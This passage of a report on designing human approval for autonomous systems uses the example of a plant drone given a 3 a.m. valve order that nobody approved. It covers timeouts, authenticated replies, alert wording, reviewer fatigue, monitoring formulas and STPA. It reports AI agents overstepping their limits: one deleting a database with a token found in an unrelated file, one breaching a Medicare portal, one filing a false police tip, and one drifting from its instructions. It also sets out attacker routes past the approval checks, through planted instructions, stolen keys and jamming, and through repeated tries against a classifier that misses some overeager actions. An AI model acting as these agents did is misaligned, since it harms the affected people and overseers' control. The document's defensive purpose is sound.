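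| Software agent | Paused before its next change | It has moved half of a database | Finish or undo the step, then pause |

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The IMO (2026) describes the code as goal-based, meaning it sets the results a ship must achieve more than the means. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), crew members on board or ashore should be able to intervene or override the system. A ship still needs a safe state, because the crew ashore may be out of contact.

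DSP-8, one of two Department of Defense design precepts on reaching a safe state, calls for an abort function that ends an operation, moves the system to a safe state and alerts whoever is in control. In one of the department's examples, an aircraft flying a fixed pattern meets another aircraft, breaks off and flies to a different waypoint. Each machine in a group also needs its own abort, in case it fails to act on a command sent to all of them.

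DSP-11 calls for a safe state, configured in advance, that the system enters after a serious failure, such as the unexpected loss of its command link. The department's examples show how the preparation can go wrong:

- An aircraft with no return points in its navigation software would keep flying until it was out of range.
- An uncrewed boat with a snapped steering cable entered its preset "safe" state and went round in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch could have prevented this.
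- A ground vehicle that lost its command signal did better. It drove to a preset exit point at reduced speed, using sensors at the rear to avoid obstacles.

### The controller as a state machine

A state machine is a set of states with a condition for each change between them. The drone's controller should keep a separate state for each task, so the valve order can wait while the photography continues. "Working" means the controller is checking the task or carrying it out.

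| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Suspended | The task needs an approval that it does not have |
| Suspended | Waiting | The controller has confirmed a safe state and sent the question |
| Suspended | Timed out | It could not send the question before the deadline |
| Waiting | Approved | A person with authority approves this task before the deadline, and the answer passes authentication |
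| Waiting | Refused | A person with authority refuses, or the sender withdraws the order |
| Waiting | Timed out | The deadline passes |
| Approved | Working | The task passes every check again |
| Approved | Suspended | A check fails, for example because someone has closed the area |

"Refused" and "timed out" are final states, and a task that reaches either one can return only as a new order. An abort cancels a task in any state, although an arm already turning a valve may first have to reach a safe position.

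"Suspended" and "waiting" are separate because a system that has stopped a task is not necessarily safe yet. Under operational precept OSP-2, people should consider a system unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state.

The deadline depends partly on the battery:

longest wait = flight time left − time to reach the landing place − reserve

If the drone has 15 minutes of flight time left, needs two to reach the landing place and keeps three in reserve, it can wait for ten minutes. If the order expires sooner, the drone can wait only until then.

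Suppose the drone is photographing pipe rack 4 when the 3 a.m. order to open the valve at tank 7 arrives without the site chief's approval. The plant's procedure is to ask the operator to confirm the order and then ask the site chief for a decision.

| Time | Event | State of the valve order |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00:00 | The order passes authentication, but there is no approval | Working, then suspended |
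| 3:00:02 | The drone confirms that its arm is locked and asks the operator. It continues taking photographs | Waiting |
| 3:02 | The operator has not answered. The drone sends the question to the site chief's phone | Waiting |
| 3:06 | The site chief has not answered either. The drone calls him again | Waiting |
| 3:10 | The deadline passes. The drone cancels the order, reports this and flies back | Timed out |
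| 3:12 | The drone lands | Timed out |
| 3:14 | The site chief wakes up and approves the order. The controller rejects the approval as too late | Timed out |

The last row is there because the site chief was answering a question about conditions at 3:00, which may have changed since. The Department of Defense also suggests considering a limit on how long undelivered messages remain valid. If the site chief still wants the valve open, he can look at the current pictures and issue a new order.

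### Lost links and minimal risk manoeuvres

Regulators already require some machines to have a plan for losing contact or being unable to continue. The consolidated EU drone rules (European Union, 2025) set the same requirements for class C2 (drones under 4 kg) and class C3 (drones under 25 kg). Unless it is tethered, the drone must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost command link or, if that fails, to end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people in the air or on the ground. The manufacturer's instructions must describe what the drone does when it loses the link. The drone must also warn its pilot of a low battery early enough for a safe landing.

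When the drone loses contact, the plant's advance directive lets it continue with the photographs already ordered. For a drone in class C3, that permission needs a time limit. The drone might keep working for two minutes while it tries to reconnect, and then fly to its landing place. It should also distinguish between expected and unexpected losses of contact, as the Department of Defense advises. Losing contact for twenty seconds behind a steel tank is normal, but in open air it may be a sign of jamming.

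The United States has not finalised an equivalent rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule was still under federal review. The aviation industry has its own lost-link procedure, DO-400, but the Federal Aviation Administration had not yet considered it as official guidance when Unmanned Airspace described it.

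*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires fully automated vehicles to have a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings the vehicle to a stop in a stable condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless it has a severe failure, and it must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road.

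| | Lost-link procedure for drones | Minimal risk manoeuvre for vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The command link fails | The vehicle can no longer drive itself, reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or has an accident |
| Response | Recover the link or end the flight | Warn others, slow down and stop |
| Who or what allows it to resume | Depends on the maker's recovery method | Self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone |

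A driverless car that loses contact with remote staff doesn't have to stop if it can drive safely without them. Under the Commission's regulation, a remote operator is optional and may not drive the vehicle. Once the car has stopped, however, the operator can ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

Both rules respond to technical problems, and neither replaces a deadline on unanswered questions. At 3 a.m. the drone's link works and nothing is broken. A stop caused by a fault also ends differently. A car can test its own brakes and find that the fault has gone, but the drone cannot use a self-check to find out whether the site chief has approved the valve order.

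An autonomous vehicle can follow the rules and still stop in a bad place. A UN body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The UN drafts use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the vehicle's final state. In proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, examples of this state range from parking in the nearest spot to stopping in the traffic lane.

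GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April comment on the draft's reporting rules by SAE, an engineering standards body. SAE noted that companies would not have to report a vehicle that reached this condition in an unsafe location, and that the regulation did not define what an unsafe location was. If the adopted text leaves this unchanged, regulators might receive no reports of cars that stopped as designed but in the wrong place, as driverless cars did during San Francisco's power cut. A plant should log where its drones wait as well as whether they stopped.

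### When nobody answers

Claude Code keeps working when its classifier blocks an action, and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so Anthropic's software ends the process at that point.

The limits rarely affect an agent that behaves well. At the published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would have to take about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 blocks. The limits are less reliable at stopping an agent that keeps trying. The classifier missed 17% of overeager actions. If the misses were independent, an agent that tried three such actions would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through before the limit applied. For work on valves, the drone should therefore ask a person after the first block.

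A coding agent can reasonably end its process while it waits, because its files usually remain on the disk. A drone that ended its flight software in mid-air would fall. If nobody replies, both systems should leave the disputed task undone.

Silence should never count as consent, because it has too many other causes. The site chief may be asleep, his phone may be out of battery, or the message may not have reached him. If he misses one call in ten whether the order is good or bad, his silence gives the drone no information about the order. Refusing the 3 a.m. order therefore still does far less harm on average than carrying it out without approval.

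Counting silence as consent would also reward an attacker for blocking the answer. Someone with the operator's stolen key would only need to send the order and jam the radio for ten minutes, so the approval step would not protect the plant during an attack. After an accident, investigators would find that no person had made the decision.

### Emergencies

The hardest objection to answer is that waiting can also do harm. Suppose the stain at tank 7 is a real leak, the liquid is spreading towards a crew, and neither the operator nor the site chief answers. If the drone only hovers until its deadline, people could die.

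The drone can take many emergency actions without new approval if the plant has authorised them beforehand. It can sound an alarm, warn the crew through a loudspeaker, call the fire brigade and send pictures to everyone on duty. The plant should also have fixed safety equipment that shuts down a process without the drone's help.

The site chief can go further by approving an emergency action in advance, for example:

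*Close the valve at tank 7 if two separate gas detectors are above their limit, the camera shows liquid under the pipe, and I have not answered within 60 seconds. Valid until 6:00.*

Before he signs this order, the plant's engineers should check that closing the valve can't raise the pressure dangerously elsewhere. The order covers only closing this valve.

When nobody answers, the drone acts on a decision the site chief has already made about that specific act. His silence is only one condition of that decision, so the drone isn't treating silence as consent, as a critic might object. Similarly, doctors in many countries may give urgent treatment to an unconscious patient because the law permits it, not because the patient has failed to object.

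The distinction leaves some risk, because an attacker who jams the link satisfies one of the conditions and then has to fool only the detectors and the camera. Advance approval therefore suits actions that the plant could tolerate if the drone took them by mistake. Closing a valve that engineers have checked may qualify, but opening one that releases chemicals does not.

Some emergencies will still fit no advance order. The drone might conclude that closing an unlisted valve would save someone, and if it is right, the rule forbidding it makes the outcome worse. The case for keeping the rule is that the drone's judgement is least reliable in situations nobody planned for, and that an exception for "obvious emergencies" would let anyone who can stage an emergency get the drone to operate the valves. After such an incident, the plant should decide whether to add an advance order for that valve.

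### Keeping a system idle on purpose

An attacker who can't get the valve opened may still be able to stop the inspections. If every disputed order halted the whole drone for ten minutes, six an hour would keep it idle all day. The stranger with a radio can't do this if the drone drops his packets and carries on, but other people can get further:

- Someone who has taken over the contractor's account can send genuine orders that he has no authority to give.
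- Someone who can edit the maintenance log can plant instructions that the planning agent has to report.
- Someone inside the fence can pour water under the pipes, so that the drone keeps finding possible leaks.

An attacker can also stop a software agent's work by triggering its safeguards. If a planted instruction leads Claude Code to attempt three forbidden actions in a row and the classifier blocks them all, an unattended job will end. That is still better than letting the actions through.

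Suspending only the disputed task removes most of the benefit to the attacker. If the drone spends two seconds checking each order and sending a question, six orders an hour take up 12 seconds instead of the whole hour. A system should stop other work only if the dispute affects that work too. For example, if a message raises doubt about whether a valve job already in progress was approved, the arm may have to let go and back away.

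Rate limits help with the disputes that do interrupt work. Suppose each dispute stops work for three minutes and the controller accepts two an hour from any one sender. The sender can then waste at most six minutes an hour, or 10% of the drone's time. The drone logs any further disputed orders and refuses them without asking anyone. It adds repeated orders for the same task to the question that is already open. For stains, the drone could keep one question open per location and update the photographs attached to it.

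The limit must apply to each sender separately, or an attacker could use up the drone's questions and stop the operator from getting one through. Real danger signals need to be exempt. Even with separate limits, a thief with the operator's key can use up the operator's allowance. The Department of Defense also warns that processing urgent messages must not push the system into an unsafe state or keep it there.

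The drone can use a second channel to the operator and the site chief, such as a mobile phone connection with its own key, to report that disputed orders are accumulating. The site chief can then call the operator to ask whether he sent them and, if he didn't, withdraw the stolen key. The two channels should share as little equipment as possible, because an attacker who takes over a shared control station controls both.

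A strong jammer may block both channels at once. The drone can then finish its time-limited photography and land, but it can't do more until contact returns. The plant misses an inspection, and the valve at tank 7 stays as it was. When the link comes back, the drone should start from its planned state rather than resume the order that was waiting when the link failed.

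## The person who answers

The drone's question about the valve at tank 7 reaches the site chief's phone at 3:02. He has eight minutes to decide and may have been asleep. The plant can make a good decision more likely by choosing carefully whom the drone contacts and what information it sends. Even so, studies show that people in similar roles often approve things they should refuse.

### Whom the drone asks

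Marron and colleagues list what designers should settle before a machine asks for help, including whether the helper should be nearby or in a control centre, what skills the helper needs and what the machine should tell them. If a task lacks approval, the helper also needs the authority to approve it. A fitter standing beside tank 7 may know more about the valve than anyone else, but his answer doesn't count as approval. The site chief can phone him and consider his answer when deciding.

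The plant should fix the order of contacts in advance, with a time limit for each:

| Time | Person | What he can do |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | Operator | Confirm that he sent the order, or withdraw it |
| 3:02 | Site chief | Approve or refuse |
| 3:06 | Deputy on duty | Approve or refuse, if the site chief gave him this authority before the shift |
| 3:10 | Nobody | The order lapses |

The drone should ask the operator first because he can quickly say whether he sent the order, though his confirmation can't replace the missing approval. It should call his phone, because a thief at his control station would confirm the order. If the operator says he didn't send it, the drone should refuse the order and warn the site chief that someone may have stolen the key.

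Calling a deputy at 3:06 uses the last four minutes better than calling the site chief again. The drone's policy has to list the deputy by name, or the drone might accept approval from whoever picks up the phone. A manager who already works nights may be a better first choice than a site chief asleep at home.

A refusal from either of them should be final. Otherwise a sender could repeat the order until he reached someone willing to approve it.

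### Decisions for two people

Some AI systems identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions.

A chemical plant could reserve the same rule for a few decisions:

- opening a valve while people are working nearby
- overriding a gas alarm
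- adding a person or a key to the list of those who can approve valve work

One person should be enough to refuse or to stop the drone, since a second signature would only delay the safer choice.

If each of two reviewers lets through 5% of bad orders and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% get past both. But the plant also loses more good orders. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of good orders, the pair refuses about 2%. If each answers 90% of orders in time, both do so for only 81%.

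The reviewers' mistakes won't be independent if the second sees that the first has approved. The drone should therefore send the question to both at once and hide each reviewer's answer from the other until both have replied. That doesn't help if both are looking at the same misleading photograph.

### What the alert contains

A bad alert for the 3 a.m. order might read:

*WARNING: Authorisation exception, command 4471, unit D-02. OK / Cancel*

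The site chief can't tell from the message that the question is about a valve. He also can't tell whether "Cancel" would cancel the order or just close the message, or what happens if he goes back to sleep. Pressing "OK" is the easiest way to make the phone stop ringing.

A good alert would look more like this:

| Field | Text on the site chief's phone |
|---|---|
| Task | Open the valve at tank 7 |
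| Claimed source | The operator's control station, at 3:00. The code is correct. The operator has not answered his phone |
| Failed check | Authorisation: no approval from you in the last 60 minutes |
| Reason given by the sender | Delivery due this morning (not checked) |
| If you do nothing | The valve stays closed and the order lapses. The delivery may be late |
| Time left | 8 minutes, until 3:10 |
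| Evidence | Live picture of the valve; work permits open near tank 7 |
| Choices | Refuse, call the operator, or approve once by typing the tank number |

The controller should fill in this form from its own records. If the planning software wrote the alert, a planted instruction in a work permit could make the order sound urgent and routine. The sender's reason can be useful, but the alert has to mark it as unchecked.

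The form follows principles that chemical plants already use for alarms. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* also raises the question of what happens if someone ignores or misses the alarm.

Eight minutes may be too short. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' organisation, assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the effect. If the plant expects the site chief to check pressures before he answers, the drone should call both him and the operator at 3:00.

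The wording of an alert also affects the decision. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people monitor simulated driverless cars and decide which ones needed a remote operator. The participants sent help 92% of the time when a car's message asked for it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. An alert that described the 3 a.m. order as "probably legitimate" might therefore lead the site chief to approve it before he had looked at the picture. The drone should explain which check failed and leave the decision to him.

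People also need to know what the machine is doing while they decide what to do. In the same experiment, the longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, when participants couldn't see any progress. An amber border that marked a stop as probably temporary reduced needless interventions, but it also reduced some that the researchers had expected people to make. The drone could send a short update, such as "arm locked, still photographing rack 4", as long as it has checked that the arm is locked.

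### Why the reply needs authentication

Suppose a thief has the operator's key and orders the drone to open the valve. If the drone asks for approval and accepts any "yes" that arrives over the same link, the thief can approve his own order. Asking then only adds a log entry that makes the order look legitimate.

The reply therefore has to pass the same checks as a command, with a key that belongs to the approver alone:

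1. The controller gives the question a random number that it has never used before. It also computes a short code from the exact text of the order.
2. It signs the question and sends it to the site chief's phone, which checks the signature and displays the order.
3. The site chief unlocks his private key and decides. The phone signs his decision together with the random number, the code and the time.
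4. The controller checks the signature, and checks that this person may approve this task.
5. It checks that the number and the code belong to a question that is still open. Then it puts the order through every check again.

The random number prevents a thief from reusing last week's approval. The code stops him from getting approval for the valve at tank 1 and attaching it to an order for tank 7. Without the drone's signature on the question, an attacker could send the site chief false questions until he stopped taking them seriously. Refusals also need a signature, or anyone could block the plant's legitimate orders.

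An ordinary text message or phone call isn't enough to confirm an approval, since an attacker can fake a number and imitate a voice. The site chief's key also shouldn't be on the operator's station or anywhere an AI agent can read files. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database found the token it used in an unrelated file. An agent that found an approver's key could sign its own permission.

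None of this shows the controller whether the site chief read the alert, because the signature is just as valid if he pressed the button half asleep.

### The study with 1,053 testers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people approve something they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers used Claude Code, which asked their permission to run individual commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command did not run.

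The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, the classifier described earlier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported where the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Software blocked | Software allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the software and the testers, they would have blocked 943, only six more than the software alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the software caught, but only about 5% of the ones it missed. The second figure rests on just six commands, but the gap suggests that commands that were hard for the software were also hard for people. Someone who checks the software's decisions may therefore catch fewer of its mistakes than their average block rate would suggest.

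A second tester wouldn't have helped much either. If two people each approve 86.4% of dangerous commands independently, about 75% still get through.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the software's rate stayed the same. Tiredness or habit is the obvious explanation. Part of the drop could also be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may make up more of the testers who got that far.

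Data from ordinary users is consistent with this. They approve 97% of the prompts for single actions, which doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because most of the actions are probably safe. But when Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. This shows that people read plans, but not how well they spot harmful ones, since they may often reject a plan because they want a different design.

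Many users have also stopped answering. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The study has several limits:

- The testers worked in a test environment and not on projects of their own, so a mistake cost them nothing. Someone protecting his own data, or a plant full of people, would probably look more closely.
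- They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for. That may have made them more careful than usual, or more inclined to trust that nothing could go wrong.
- Anthropic was assessing its own product, shortly before making automated review the default.
- The published comparison doesn't show how many harmless commands each side blocked in this study. A reviewer that blocks everything would score 100%.

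The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these limits to fully explain. But the result applies less to a site chief who gets one question a week about a valve he knows, because the testers saw their dangerous command among many routine ones. The study can't separate the effect of those routine commands from the effect of the testers themselves.

### Alarms and remote operators

Hospitals have a longer record of how people respond to such a stream. Research cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (August 2026) found that devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, roughly one every 105 seconds. More than 80% need no action. Staff who hear so many become less sensitive to them and respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies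 of alarm fatigue* cites several studies in which more than 60% of alarms got no timely response, and a count of 80 deaths linked to alarms in the United States between January 2009 and June 2012.

Chemical plants have the same problem. Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion, according to HSE. The IChemE Safety Centre now sets a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes on average, and rates more than two as poor. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. Only about 5% of alarms should have high priority.

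The plant can use that standard to work out how many drones one person can answer. Fifty drones that each ask three questions in an eight-hour shift produce 150 questions, or about three every ten minutes. That rate is already in the poor range, even without counting the plant's other alarms. Five drones would produce about one question every half hour. The targets come from large control rooms, and the centre advises smaller plants to adjust them.

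Supervising machines without waiting for them to ask questions is even harder. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports the main results of the Coventry experiment, in which 24 participants monitored between three and nine simulated vehicles. They did best with five to seven. With only three, some called for help when the vehicle didn't need it. The paper concludes that people can handle nine for a short time without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's own summary describes a considerable drop at nine. Each trial lasted 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show how people perform at the end of a night shift.

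Waymo's ratio of one remote helper to 43 cars is less alarming than it looks next to these numbers, because its staff answer questions from the cars and don't watch all of them continuously. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of research on remote operation, casts doubt on business plans in which one person supervises more than 30 vehicles, citing communication delays and divided attention.

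British inspectors limit how much a plant can rely on a person. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant can count an alarm that needs a human response as cutting the risk of a major accident by at most a factor of ten, unless the whole arrangement meets the standard for automatic safety systems. The guidance covers alarms, not requests for approval, but the comparison is useful. In the cost calculation for the 3 a.m. order, asking was better than refusing only if the site chief approved fewer than about 3.5% of bad orders, a reduction by a factor of almost 30. A plant shouldn't assume a reduction that large without measuring it.

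### Letting software review most requests

One could conclude from this evidence that software should review most requests and leave people the few that matter. The software doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's study it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands. Getting fewer requests should also help people take each one seriously.

Critics can object that the software still let through 116 dangerous commands, or 11%. It also misses some kinds of action, such as overeager ones, more often than others. An attacker can study it and repeat a trick that works, which is harder with different people because they make different mistakes. The software may also lack facts that aren't in any file, such as that a crew has gone back to tank 7 to fetch a tool. And if there is an accident, no person will have made the decision that led to it.

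People may also get out of practice. A site chief who gets a message from the drone twice a year has to remember what a work permit looks like on his phone before he can judge whether the one in front of him is in order.

These objections matter most where the software can approve a dangerous task by itself. The plant can avoid that by letting the software refuse valve orders or pass them to a person, but never approve them. A mistake then causes a delay or an unnecessary question. The software can also approve orders for photographs, where a mistake means a second flight.

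### Repairing the human role

Others conclude that the role needs fixing. Asking someone to approve hundreds of small steps is a poor test of human judgement, and the plant could give that person fewer, larger decisions. For example, the site chief might approve one plan for the morning instead of each valve movement. The plan would list three valves, the order in which the drone will turn them and the conditions under which it must stop.

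A plan is easier to judge than a single step because it shows what the steps are for. However, approving a plan also gives the system more freedom to act afterwards. OpenAI's Sol agent started from a clear instruction and departed from it 82 messages later. The controller therefore has to compare each step with the approved plan and ask for approval again if one doesn't match.

Training can teach reviewers to recognise a bad order and let them practise refusing one from a superior. Anthropic's study didn't test whether training helps. The testers were professionals and the commands were clearly dangerous, so lack of knowledge may not have been the main problem.

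Test alerts address inattention more directly. The plant occasionally sends the site chief a false order that he should refuse, and tells him afterwards how he did. The controller must mark the order as a test in a record he can't see, so that the valve never moves if he approves it. Anthropic's swapped prompt was a similar test, though the company used it to measure people's performance rather than improve it.

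Such tests add to the number of alerts, and a reviewer who expects them may refuse more good orders out of caution. Worse, he may mistake a real attack for a test and not report it. The plant should require the same response to tests and real attacks, and send no tests during an emergency.

It also takes many tests to show that a reviewer is careful, though a few can reveal one who approves everything. To show with 95% confidence that the site chief approves fewer than 3.5% of bad orders, the plant would need him to refuse 85 planted orders in a row. At one a week, that takes more than a year and a half.

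The two approaches differ mainly over whether people become reliable again once the routine questions are gone. No result here settles that. Testers caught few dangerous commands in long sessions, which suggests that fewer questions would help, but they missed about 83% even early in a session. A plant would be unwise to depend on either approach alone for a valve that could kill someone. Human Factors 101 quotes HSE as writing in 1997 that "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm". A mechanical lock or an automatic shutdown has to remain in place in case the person who answers gets it wrong.

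### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's text, providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it, disregard, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

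Except for the two-person rule for identification, these clauses let people intervene but don't require the system to ask first. A drone that closed the valve at tank 7 without being told to could still have a working stop button. The article also sets no maximum false approval rate, so a provider could warn reviewers about automation bias and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force and delayed it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates:

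| High-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as machinery and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Either date might apply to the plant's drone, or neither, depending on what the drone does and whether its AI is a safety component. A plant that is buying one now and expects to fly it until 2030 has good reason to ask the maker about Article 14 before signing.

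### Reporting after the event

Sometimes the system acts without asking anyone. People then have to spend time finding out what it did and telling those affected. Two examples from 2026 are the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal in Australia and the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
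| The company knew | By 12 August | 28 September |
| The company told those affected | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days until the company knew | Up to 54 | 72 |
| Days from then until the notice | At least 29 | 9 |

The Medicare dates come from government e-mails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs. It later said it spent the time before the notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

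OpenAI then sent the notice to the wrong place, an e-mail address where members of the public report security problems, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the e-mail, so the government was also slow to escalate the matter. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI's delay and its choice of channel.

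*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records, but nobody there knew about it until Anthropic pointed it out. The site that received the tip had marked it as spam, so it never reached a detective. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

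On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced deadlines for publishing such incidents. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, including those that may require notifying an outsider. A break-in like the one at Medicare would probably count as complex. These targets are for telling the public, and an affected organisation needs to know sooner.

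The plant should give the first warning without waiting for the investigation. If the drone has touched a valve without approval, whoever discovers it phones the site chief at once. Within 24 hours, the site chief phones the owner of any equipment or data involved, even if he can only say what happened and what he doesn't know yet. The warning counts as delivered only when a named person confirms receiving it. If nobody does so within an hour, the site chief calls the next person on the list.

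In Philadelphia, even an immediate call would have saved only nine of the 81 days, because Anthropic took the other 72 to notice. Someone should compare the drone's movements with its orders at the end of every shift, while the crew that worked near tank 7 is still on site.

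## Showing that a system meets the requirement

Nobody can test the sentence "seek human help before acting" as it stands. One assessor might accept a drone that asks for help after its arm has gripped the valve at tank 7. Another might reject a drone that asked in time but got no answer. A testable version has to settle such points:

*Whenever a source proposes a task that it has no authority to order, the system does not carry out the task unless and until a person with authority approves it, and it sends an alert within T seconds.*

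The plant chooses T. Five seconds would suit the drone, which took two to ask about the 3 a.m. order.

### The requirement in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Software can check such statements against a design or a log. For any task x, the requirement becomes:

G( (P(x) ∧ ¬A(x)) → ( (¬E(x) W H(x)) ∧ F≤T N(x) ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
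|---|---|
| x | One proposed task, with its own number |
| P(x) | A source proposes x at this moment |
| A(x) | That source has authority to order x, here and now |
| E(x) | The system is carrying out x |
| H(x) | A person with authority approves x |
| N(x) | The system sends an alert about x, or adds x to an open alert |
| ¬, ∧, → | "Not", "and", "if … then" |
| G | At every moment |
| W | "Unless and until": the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or for ever if it never does |
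| F≤T | At some moment within the next T seconds |

The requirement uses W because the ordinary "until" of temporal logic also requires that the approval eventually comes, so the drone would violate the requirement if the site chief never answered. The alert needs a time limit because without one, no test could show that an alert was missing, as the drone might still send it later.

For the 3 a.m. order, P(x) is true at 3:00:00, and A(x) is false because the site chief's approval is missing. The drone sends an alert two seconds later and never starts the task, so it meets the requirement. If the arm began to turn the valve at 3:05, a program reading the log would find a breach at that moment.

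The formula covers both the stranger's message and the stain if the plant treats the drone's own software as a source, as in the order of checks. A(x) is then false in both cases, so the arm must stay off the valve and an alert must go out. When an order or a standing order covers a task, A(x) is true and the drone needn't ask for permission.

There are two loopholes. Once somebody has approved a task, the formula allows the drone to start it five hours later, when the approval has expired. It also applies only to proposed tasks, so planning software that drove the arm directly, without proposing anything, would escape it. A shorter formula closes both:

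G( S(x) → C(x) )

S(x) means the system starts x. C(x) means x has current authority, either from its source or from an unexpired approval. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that enforces rules of this kind on AI agents, where an action is permitted only after a specific guard. To enforce the rule on the drone, the designer has to route every command to the arm through the controller.

A deadline that depends on the battery needs one more step, because T in the formula is a fixed number. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) solves a similar problem by calculating the deadline when the request arises and storing it with the request. The drone could write "3:10" into its question, and the monitor would only have to compare two clock times.

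The controller can always hold the arm still, but it can't send an alert over a jammed link. The plant should therefore decide what counts as an alert when the link is down, perhaps an alarm on the drone and an entry in its log. The plant also has to write its exceptions into the formula, such as raising an alert for badly signed routine messages only after 20 in one minute.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

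A formula covers only the dangers that its author has thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding others, including accidents in which every part works as designed. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs produced a false signal when the legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground. The engineers had expected the signal, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements.

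An analyst works through four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, meaning actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment.
4. Work out how each of them could come about.

In the third step, the analyst asks four questions about every control action. What if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long? For escalation at the plant, the answers might be:

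| Kind | Example | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The drone's software proposes closing the valve under the stain, and the controller passes the task to the arm without asking | Valve work always needs a current approval |
| Given wrongly | The arm is closing a valve with approval when the camera finds a second stain. The drone suspends everything to ask about it and leaves the valve half open | Suspend only the disputed task |
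| Too early, too late or out of order | The drone asks after its arm has started to turn the valve | The answer must come before the arm moves |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The site chief doesn't pick up, so the drone ends the suspension and closes the valve | Silence can only cancel a task |

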